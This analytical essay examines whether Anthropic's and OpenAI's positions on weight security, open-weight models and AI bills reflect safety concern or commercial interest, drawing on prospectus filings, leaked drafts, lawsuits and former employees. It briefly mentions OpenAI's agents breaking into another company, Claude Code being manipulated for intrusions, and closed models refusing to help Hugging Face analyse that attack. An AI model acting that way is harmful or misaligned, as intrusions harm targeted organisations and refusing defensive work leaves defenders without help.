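Clark answered publicly that working with start-ups had persuaded Anthropic of the value of simple rules, with a threshold to protect small companies. He also offered to work with Sacks on a federal standard. His answer addresses the concern about start-ups fairly well, but Anthropic's most direct open-weight competitors include Meta and some large Chinese companies, which an exemption for small firms would not protect.

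Sacks's charge has its own problems. According to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, a reporter who heard the speech thought it sounded like a sincere account of a technologist's reservations and doubted that a sophisticated strategy would make enemies in this way. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called it "a convenient line" to treat talk of AI safety as merely a commercial tactic.

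### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026 the argument moved from start-ups to open-weight models. Chinese models had become popular with American businesses, and the Trump administration was debating what to do about them. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both labs were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a big problem for researchers.

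OpenAI was less hostile to open-weight models than the headline suggests. It had warned about distillation, but its spokesperson said that advances in Chinese open-weight models "are not an argument against openness". The company wanted openness within a national framework but hadn't explained how that would work.

On 24 July, after the Chinese lab Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, Nvidia and Microsoft led a public letter defending open weights (Fortune, 2026). The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that developers lose control of them after release. It asked officials to avoid premature restrictions and defended ordinary distillation, but accepted targeted action against unlawful copying. By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories.

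OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend after publication, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Axios also suggested that how a company makes money helps predict its position. This fits Nvidia well, since it sells more chips when more companies run models. It fits OpenAI and Google less well, because they signed even though they earn their AI revenue mostly from closed models.

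Signing was easy for both, since they publish some open-weight models and the letter didn't commit them to anything specific. OpenAI's signature is therefore only weak evidence that it didn't want to burden open-weight competitors. Anthropic's refusal to sign isn't good evidence that it did want to, because a lab secretly planning to hinder open models could have signed a vague letter in their favour and drawn less suspicion.

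#### Amodei's denial

Amodei replied within days in a post that denied Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He opposed stopping American businesses from using Chinese models, because the people who would misuse a model are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wrote that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal".

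He asked for three things:

- Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment for China, including action against smuggling.
- A crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.
- Compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

Amodei agreed with the letter that open models widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control, but disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. In biology, he thought a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing defences would take years. He wanted tests to settle the matter, and mentioned recent research by Anthropic and AE Studio that might make open-weight models safer.

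The denial was easy to make. His rejection of the ban is better evidence because a ban would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest competition. His praise for harmless open models matters for the same reason, since they take customers from Anthropic.

The testing proposal is more ambiguous. Amodei wrote that it would have to be global and include China to be effective. If only the United States adopted it, the result would be very close to the protectionist ban he had just rejected, because American companies would have to avoid untested Chinese models while criminals kept downloading them.

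That month, closed commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents, so the company ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 events in hours. The incident is evidence that restricting open models could hurt defenders. It is weak evidence about Amodei's motives, because he could be sincere but wrong about the balance between attack and defence.

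### Thresholds and moats

Provos made the best case for the capture explanation a week before the open letter. He pointed out that Anthropic already pays for safety teams, lawyers, evaluators and lobbyists. If the law required every serious competitor to have the same, they would have to take on an expense that Anthropic now bears alone, and this would hinder them.

Anthropic's framework covers models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. This exempts small labs, but Provos argued that the framework would cover a well-funded challenger just as that company became a threat, perhaps before it had any revenue. Anthropic also proposed replacing the computing threshold with a test of capability as training gets cheaper, which could bring in more developers.

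Provos conceded that the current thresholds might spare the makers of GLM and Kimi. If so, Anthropic's proposal would burden Anthropic, OpenAI and Google but exempt some of the cheapest open-weight competitors, which would count against the idea that it was meant to hold those competitors back. A capability test could cover them later, so this explanation depends more on how the thresholds change than on their current level.

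He also argued that the government could never recall downloaded weights, so the rules would control "lawful American users, not the capability". This is consistent with his claim that the rules would protect Anthropic's profits, because lawful American users are also the customers Anthropic wants.

Provos's argument is mainly about who would benefit. He wrote that rules which burden cheap substitutes protect high prices "whatever mix of safety conviction and commercial interest produced" them. In *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya was more favourable and thought that capability thresholds with an exemption for smaller developers were the right structure. But it warned that a rich lab can handle the burden of testing more easily than a small open-source team, and that the labs shouldn't set the thresholds alone.

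### The labs' positions on four bills

Each of these bills set out particular duties for a lab to support or oppose.

| Bill | Main duties | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Weight security; reasonable care to prevent catastrophes | Asked for changes, then gave cautious approval | Opposed |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Published safety and security plans; incident reports | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
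| Massachusetts frontier safety bill, stronger version (2026) | Independent tests every six months; public reports; civil penalties | Endorsed | Endorsed a weaker version |
| Leaked federal draft (2026) | Outside evaluators; security protocols; a court process for blocking models | Circulated it | – |

#### SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required developers to protect models that cost more than $100 million to train against theft, even by the most sophisticated attackers. This is almost exactly what the labs had been recommending. The bill would also have burdened open-weight developers, because it required developers to take reasonable care that their models didn't enable a catastrophe, including copies that other people had modified cheaply. Meta had good reason to worry because it published its weights.

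OpenAI and Google opposed the bill, as did Meta. If either had mainly wanted to burden open-weight competitors, supporting the bill would have been an excellent way to do it. OpenAI argued that Congress, not the states, should deal with the subject. A simpler explanation is that the bill would have burdened OpenAI and Google too, and that this mattered more to them than its effect on Meta. Most of Wei's interviewees feared that companies would seek weak rules, and the two companies' opposition fits that fear.

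Anthropic's position was in between. It asked legislators to drop a planned regulatory agency and to limit the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After they amended the bill, Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that its benefits likely outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The changes Anthropic wanted would have eased the burden on both Anthropic and Meta, so they look more like ordinary corporate caution than an attempt to hinder open models.

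#### SB 53 and Massachusetts

SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they secure unreleased weights. It doesn't restrict the open release of weights. Anthropic was the only major lab to endorse it.

The duty Anthropic accepted under SB 53 was light because the company already published a similar policy. The bill was typical of those that pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that modest ones reflecting industry practice had become law, while the most demanding had stalled. The congressional staffer's account, that companies codify what they already do, fits SB 53 better than any theory about open weights.

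In Massachusetts, Anthropic and OpenAI backed different versions of the same bill, which makes their positions easier to compare. Anthropic supported a version that required independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue. A few weeks later, OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements. Anthropic would have had to pay for the tests and publish unflattering results, so its choice is fairly good evidence that it was willing to burden itself. But frequent testing could still have helped it commercially if competitors were less prepared.

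#### The leaked draft

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had shown to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Labs could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

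Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, identified several weaknesses:

- Evaluators could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the least bothersome audit.
- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would give no deference to the department or the evaluators.
- The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to its developer, its users and the public. The draft didn't tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.
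- The bill would override frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, and stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

Hashim compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. They had published a discussion draft of the bill in June, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that version with the state laws. Like Anthropic's draft, FRONTIER would override those laws, but it would set standards for evaluators. Hashim thought Anthropic's draft was better, however, on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

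The override is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's position in June, when it told Congress not to block state AI rules unless lawmakers passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations till federal standards are set*). Its own draft would have blocked those rules in return for a law that many safety advocates thought too weak. *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as on the defensive.

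The draft is evidence that Anthropic was acting in its own interest, but it hardly supports the theory that the company wanted to burden open-weight developers. A lab trying to keep open models off the market would give officials broad power to block releases, whereas Anthropic's draft made it difficult to block any model, including Kimi and GLM. Hashim thought the company was protecting itself from a capricious government. The history supports this, since the Commerce Department had shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days in June and the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

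Anthropic soon retreated. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state laws was not precise enough, and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company would change the bill. Mowshowitz thought Cimino was addressing details and missing the central objection. Amodei went further in a post on X in early December. According to *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he admitted that the override was too broad and that Anthropic shouldn't have presented the text as a complete bill.

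He also promised that Anthropic would support internal risk assessments, mandatory tests and audits, outside evaluators with employee-level access, waiting periods before using new models for AI research, and powers to delay or block dangerous models. Federal law would mainly set a minimum that states could exceed. He defended Anthropic's earlier conduct on SB 1047 and SB 53 as an attempt to get the strictest rules politically possible.

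These proposals would burden Anthropic more than the October draft would, but stronger powers to block a release would also be more dangerous to open-weight developers. The proposals had little support from anyone who might share the supposed benefits, and regulatory capture is hard to achieve when the rest of the industry is lobbying against them. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception outside Anthropic on 1 December.

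### What the timing shows

Open-weight models weren't yet a serious commercial threat when the security campaign began. Meta released Llama 2, free for most commercial uses, three days before the White House announced the labs' promises in July 2023, but the model was well behind OpenAI's GPT-4. DeepSeek's R1 made the competition much more serious in January 2025, and by July 2026 cheap Chinese models were taking American customers.

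Fear of open-weight competitors is therefore unlikely to have been the main reason for the 2023 security proposals, but some people had foreseen the threat. In a memo leaked in May 2023, a Google researcher predicted that open-source developers would overtake the big labs, writing, "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI." Less than two weeks after the leak, Altman proposed licences for the most capable models. Lobbyists could have shared the researcher's worry, although the researcher was giving one employee's opinion and recommended working with the open-source community.

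OpenAI's support for restrictions mostly fell as open-weight competition grew, the opposite of what this motive would predict. It proposed licences in 2023, but fought SB 1047 in 2024, asked for relief from state laws in 2025 and signed the open letter in 2026. It also released its own open-weight models in August 2025. The exception is its call for regulation in September 2026, which came after its own agents had broken into another company.

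Anthropic's requests became stricter over time, as this explanation predicts. In 2023 it asked for security standards and was tentative about mandates. Within weeks of R1's release, it asked for government testing of open models. In June 2026, when it was preparing to sell shares and Chinese competitors were catching up, it asked for compulsory tests backed by the courts. But models also became more dangerous over this period, and Anthropic's own tests of R1 had given it a specific reason to worry, so a lab motivated by safety would have changed its requests at about the same time.

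## What companies told investors, courts and their own staff

AI companies write policy papers to persuade officials. What they tell investors, judges and their own employees is often better evidence of their motives, because these audiences can punish a false statement or already know enough to recognise one, but each kind of record can still mislead.

If an S-1 contains a false statement about something important, investors who lose money can sue without proving intent to deceive. They sue over risks the company hid and rarely because it exaggerated one, so lawyers list everything. Jay Ritter, a professor who studies share offerings, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

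Lawyers also worry about warnings that describe something as a possibility when it has already happened. In 2023 an American appeals court let Facebook's shareholders sue over a warning that outsiders could misuse its users' data, because the shareholders alleged that the company knew this had already happened. A careful company therefore admits what has already gone wrong. Those admissions are the most useful sentences in a prospectus, because inventing them would also be a legal risk.

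Witnesses in court and in Congress can go to prison for lying, but they can answer truthfully without volunteering anything. Executives don't usually write internal emails to impress the public, but whoever publishes the emails chooses which ones. Former employees know how a company worked, but they may be angry with it.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the filing's section on risks runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400 words, so the length of Anthropic's section mostly reflects how thorough the lawyers were rather than unusual fears at the company.

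The warnings didn't deter investors. Anthropic expected to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began. It sold more shares than that, at a higher price.

#### Theft and distillation

According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic told investors that its model weights were high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft. It also said that copying its models through distillation could make its products less distinctive, help competitors launch cheaper ones, reproduce Claude's abilities without its safety controls, and raise national security concerns.

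This document for investors discusses the commercial harm at least as much as the danger to the public. When Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distillation in February, it had stressed national security. The difference supports the trade-secret explanation only slightly, because a company has to tell investors how a threat would affect its business, even if it is more worried about bioterrorism.

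Anthropic also repeated to investors its 2025 accusation that a Chinese state-supported group had manipulated its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Zhou points out that this rests on Anthropic's word. But Anthropic probably believes it, because it repeated the claim with "high confidence" in a document that investors could sue over.

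#### Competition and regulation

Anthropic warned investors that strict AI regulation in the West might let competitors in less regulated regions innovate and grow faster. Those competitors include Chinese companies, many of which publish their weights. This is some evidence against the theory that Anthropic wants regulation to burden open-weight rivals, since the warning implies that regulation might help some of them.

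However, the passage is weaker evidence than it looks, because lawyers for a company that expected new rules to cripple its competitors would probably have written the same warning. The company wouldn't disclose that expectation in a public filing, where competition authorities and hostile senators could read it.

Anthropic was more candid about export controls. By Zhou's account, it admitted that its compliance measures hadn't always worked, that it had reported its own violations to the authorities, and that outsiders had got around its restrictions. It also told investors that future limits on serving customers linked to China could shrink its market. A lab that supported controls mainly to look tough on China would be reluctant to disclose any of this, but leaving out violations that had already happened would have been dangerous. The admissions show that a company can campaign for strict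 rules while having trouble following existing ones.

#### Catastrophic risk

Anthropic's SEC filing contains a much-quoted warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to the passage quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), these risks arise if developers lack "appropriate safeguards, oversight, and security measures", and particularly if someone misuses, replicates or weaponises the systems. Anthropic therefore told investors, as it tells lawmakers, that poor security could lead to catastrophe.

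It did so rather timidly, writing that "concerns have been raised" inside the company and elsewhere. Mowshowitz noticed the passive voice. Nolan reports that Amodei has publicly put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The lawyers and bankers may have toned the filing down, or Amodei may speak more strongly in public than he would if investors could sue him over it.

Anthropic also wrote that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to develop chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons. This is better evidence because it describes something that has already happened. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said only that it couldn't rule out such abilities. It also told investors that its safeguards were incomplete and that people had already got around them.

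These admissions make it hard to believe that Anthropic privately thinks the danger is invented, but they don't show that the danger is why it protects its weights. A company can believe that a stolen model would help terrorists and still spend most of its security budget on keeping customers.

Anthropic also gave a commercial reason to fear a catastrophe. According to Nolan, it warned that an AI disaster could do more harm than any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover. An uninsured disaster could bankrupt the company responsible, so even a completely selfish lab would have some reason to prevent one. This makes the fear explanation harder to separate from the commercial ones than it was when Anthropic was a small start-up with little to lose.

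#### Safety as a selling point

In the filing, Anthropic presents its concern for safety as a reason to invest, as well as warning of AI's dangers. On the cover, it describes its legal form as consistent with its "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports that the company also presented the share sale as a step towards reducing the risks of AI.

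One would expect this from a company that uses safety to attract investors. But Anthropic also told investors that its success depends largely on building the best frontier models, and that these might advance faster than its ability to develop safety measures for them. Mills sees a tension there that critics have long warned about. Admitting it also protected Anthropic, since shareholders can't easily complain later that they weren't told about the conflict.

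Anthropic's voting rules matter more for judging its motives than the language on the cover does. Its seven co-founders control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the directors, although Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together could overrule it. Outside shareholders therefore can't easily force the company to hurry, so investor pressure would be a poor excuse for the founders if Anthropic weakened its security to release a model sooner.

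Contracts may put more pressure on AI companies than shareholders do. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that an amendment in early November added text on AI safety and disclosed $895.4 billion of commitments for computing power. That is almost seven times the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says Anthropic had on hand. The company has to keep selling better models to pay those bills, so slowing down would be a bigger sacrifice now than in 2023, though it is also better able to withstand a short delay.

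#### Political retaliation

Anthropic told investors that its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). The passage doesn't name President Trump, but Axios thought it clearly alluded to him. According to the Axios story, quoted in Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026), the company warned that officials might "disproportionately or selectively" target it, but it had no plans to change its behaviour.

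Lawyers would have insisted on some such warning after the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic's decision to keep the same positions is more informative. By October 2026 it had concluded that talking about safety was hurting both its chances of winning contracts and its standing with the administration's China hawks, but it carried on. This counts against the explanations that in 2026 it talked about safety mainly to win contracts or to please the hawks. It is much weaker evidence about 2023, when officials welcomed the labs' warnings.

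A company could also benefit from quarrelling with this president, because some customers and recruits admire that and because the company might have expected friendlier politicians after the midterm elections. But it would then be choosing its positions for a different audience from the one in the contract and China explanations.

### OpenAI's early emails

In January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI launched as a non-profit, Ilya Sutskever emailed Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Greg Brockman about an essay that criticised the plan to share AI openly. The essay discussed a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system improves so quickly that nobody has time to correct mistakes. Sutskever reasoned that if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with an enormous amount of hardware build the unsafe one.

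He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. The "Open" in its name, he wrote, meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied, "Yup."

Seven years before the security campaign, when OpenAI had no product and no revenue, Sutskever gave a safety reason for secrecy in private, to colleagues he didn't need to impress. The practical advantage he mentioned was one that came from openness. This is fairly strong evidence that at least one founder sincerely connected secrecy with catastrophe, since a founder using safety as a cover for commercial motives would more likely have given colleagues the commercial reasons.

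The remark about recruitment is less flattering because it suggests that OpenAI's leaders were happy to benefit from a reputation for openness that they already expected to give up. People willing to do that in 2016 might also choose a public position on security because it was useful. However, the email is about publishing research, not preventing theft, and OpenAI had no model worth stealing then. In 2023, Sutskever said that competition was a more pressing reason for secrecy than safety.

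OpenAI published this email in March 2024, a few days after Musk sued the company for allegedly abandoning its original mission. It wanted to show that Musk had agreed to less openness. OpenAI would hardly have published an email recommending secrecy as a way to make money, if its files contained one. Musk's lawyers had the opposite incentive, so the exhibits in *Musk v. OpenAI* are less one-sided than either party's own selection would have been, though they are still a small part of what the founders wrote.

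One exchange in that collection, from July 2017, is about theft. Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and warned Brockman and Sutskever that China would do whatever it took to get what OpenAI developed. He suggested this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed completely and outlined a path on which the non-profit would add a for-profit company and eventually become a government project.

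OpenAI's founders were privately discussing Chinese theft six years before the labs made their promises to the White House, so OpenAI probably did not invent the worry just to suit the political mood in Washington. But in the same exchange, fear of China supported a change the founders also wanted because they needed much more money for computers than donors seemed likely to give. Musk, who raised the subject, left the board in 2018.

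The court also unsealed private notes from 2017 in which Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. The notes give some support to the suspicion that money mattered to OpenAI's founders. But they concern the company's structure and Musk's role in it, and someone who wants to become a billionaire can also be afraid of spies.

Outsiders know much less about what Anthropic's leaders wrote in private, largely because no comparable plaintiff has sued them. One exception is a message that *Wired* obtained in July 2025, in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators and that he wasn't thrilled about it, but he thought it was very hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

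Amodei's concern about authoritarian governments therefore wasn't just a performance for China hawks, since he brought it up with his own employees when it was inconvenient. He also set it aside when Anthropic needed capital. (He may have expected the message to leak, as messages to a large staff often do.)

### The break-in that OpenAI kept quiet

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker didn't reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. Executives told the board, and told staff at a meeting in April 2023, but didn't tell the public or the FBI. *The New York Times* reported the break-in in July 2024.

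According to the newspaper's sources, the executives saw no need for an announcement because the hacker hadn't taken information about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they didn't consider the incident a threat to national security.

Between the meeting and the newspaper story, OpenAI promised the White House that it would protect its unreleased weights, and published its six proposals for securing AI infrastructure. The break-in would have been an excellent example for a company that sincerely wanted the government's help against theft, but OpenAI kept it from the public. The FBI is also better than an AI lab at finding out whether a hacker works for a foreign state, so if OpenAI's main concern had been a catastrophe, it would have been sensible to report the break-in and let investigators decide.

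Some of this may have an innocent explanation. The thief took know-how but no weights, the models of early 2023 were far less dangerous than today's, and companies often keep such incidents quiet when the law doesn't require disclosure. If so, OpenAI acted like an ordinary company protecting its reputation. That behavior fits the trade-secret and contract explanations well, because a lab that wants customers to trust it with their secrets has a reason to hide the loss of its own, but it doesn't fit a company that put public safety first.

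### Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023 to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him, he said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that he had written an internal memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" against the theft of model weights or key algorithms by foreign governments. He said colleagues and some of the leadership told him the memo was helpful.

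A few weeks later, by his account, the company had a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members, which made the leadership unhappy. Human resources gave him a formal warning and, he says, told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

OpenAI's official reason for firing him was a leak. He had shared a document on safety and security measures with three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he considered sensitive. He says OpenAI told him that he was fired, rather than given another warning, because of the earlier memo.

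OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal. It told *The New York Times* that it appreciated those concerns but disagreed with many of his later claims, including his description of its security. It also said that before he joined, it had dealt with the early-2023 break-in and told the board about it. Either a different incident prompted him to write to the board, or one side has the order of events wrong. Neither side has publicly clarified this.

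Aschenbrenner had reasons to slant his account. He had lost his job, and in the same month he published a long essay arguing that AI labs needed far stricter security. His dismissal helped publicize the essay. He also started an investment firm. But OpenAI agrees that he raised security concerns while he worked there, so he didn't invent them after leaving.

Even if his whole account is true, it doesn't prove that OpenAI's public concern was fake. Many managers dislike employees who go over their heads, whatever the subject. That would have been especially sensitive at OpenAI in 2023, when the board and the chief executive ended the year in open conflict. And a human resources officer who heard about a Chinese threat may have had a reasonable worry about how suspicion would affect Chinese colleagues.

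The episode does show that people inside OpenAI disagreed about how urgent the problem was. The company later moved towards Aschenbrenner's position. In June 2024 it appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, to its board, and by 2025 it had introduced stricter vetting of staff. Nakasone's appointment would make sense if OpenAI feared Chinese spies, but also if it wanted to sell to the Pentagon.

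### Saunders's testimony

William Saunders resigned from OpenAI in February 2024 after working there for three years. That September he told a Senate subcommittee that, for long periods, he or any of hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He said OpenAI would answer that it was improving, but that he and others who had resigned doubted it would be ready in time.

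Saunders is a better witness than Aschenbrenner on this point. He left voluntarily, he was testifying to Congress, where lying is a crime, and he was describing access he had had himself. He was not neutral, since he had already joined other former employees in criticising the company. But his claim was factual, and hundreds of people could have contradicted it.

He didn't say exactly when the weaknesses existed. If OpenAI had fixed them by July 2023, when it promised the White House that it would guard against insiders, they would show only that it had a lot to do at the time. If they continued into 2024, OpenAI was campaigning for better security while its own was inadequate.

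Poor security counts against more than one explanation. A lab that feared catastrophe should have secured GPT-4 well, but so should a lab that cared only about its trade secrets, since GPT-4 was the most valuable thing it owned. Poor security is easiest to reconcile with the desire to win contracts or please China hawks, because a lab could do either, at least for a while, by only looking secure. But OpenAI still banned military customers in 2023, so it was poorly placed to win defence contracts.

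Disorder seems the most likely explanation. OpenAI was growing very quickly after ChatGPT's success, its researchers needed access to models to do their jobs, and security work slows research down. Companies neglect valuable things they sincerely intend to protect, just as people put off backing up their computers. That excuse gets weaker with time, so it was weaker by September 2024 than in the spring of 2023.

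We can infer little about what most employees thought from the number of critics. If 99% of a company's 1,000 employees are satisfied with its security, ten are still dissatisfied, and journalists can find them. Employees' silence isn't evidence that they were satisfied either. Until May 2024, when OpenAI dropped the practice after press reports, it asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

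### The records that would help most

Outsiders would learn more from a few internal documents than from more speeches. Board papers would be especially useful where a company gave something up. Those on Anthropic's training delay would show how much revenue executives expected to lose and which reasons they gave before anyone wrote an announcement. OpenAI's board papers from early 2023 would show whether the board treated the break-in as a threat to the public, a loss of property or an embarrassment. Lawyers often write minutes with future lawsuits in mind, so the slides and forecasts that directors received would probably be more candid.

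Security budgets would show whether a lab paid for more protection than its business needed, particularly if they listed the requests executives rejected.

Lobbying drafts from before and after legal review would show who changed what. Anthropic's leaked federal bill left out several ideas that its chief executive had just proposed in public. An earlier draft might show whether the policy team never included them, lawyers removed them as too vague, or a lobbyist thought they would hurt the company. Comments in the margin would be even more useful. Companies can keep much of this from a court by claiming it was confidential legal advice, but the Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed both Anthropic and OpenAI about their safeguards and may already have some of the less protected papers.
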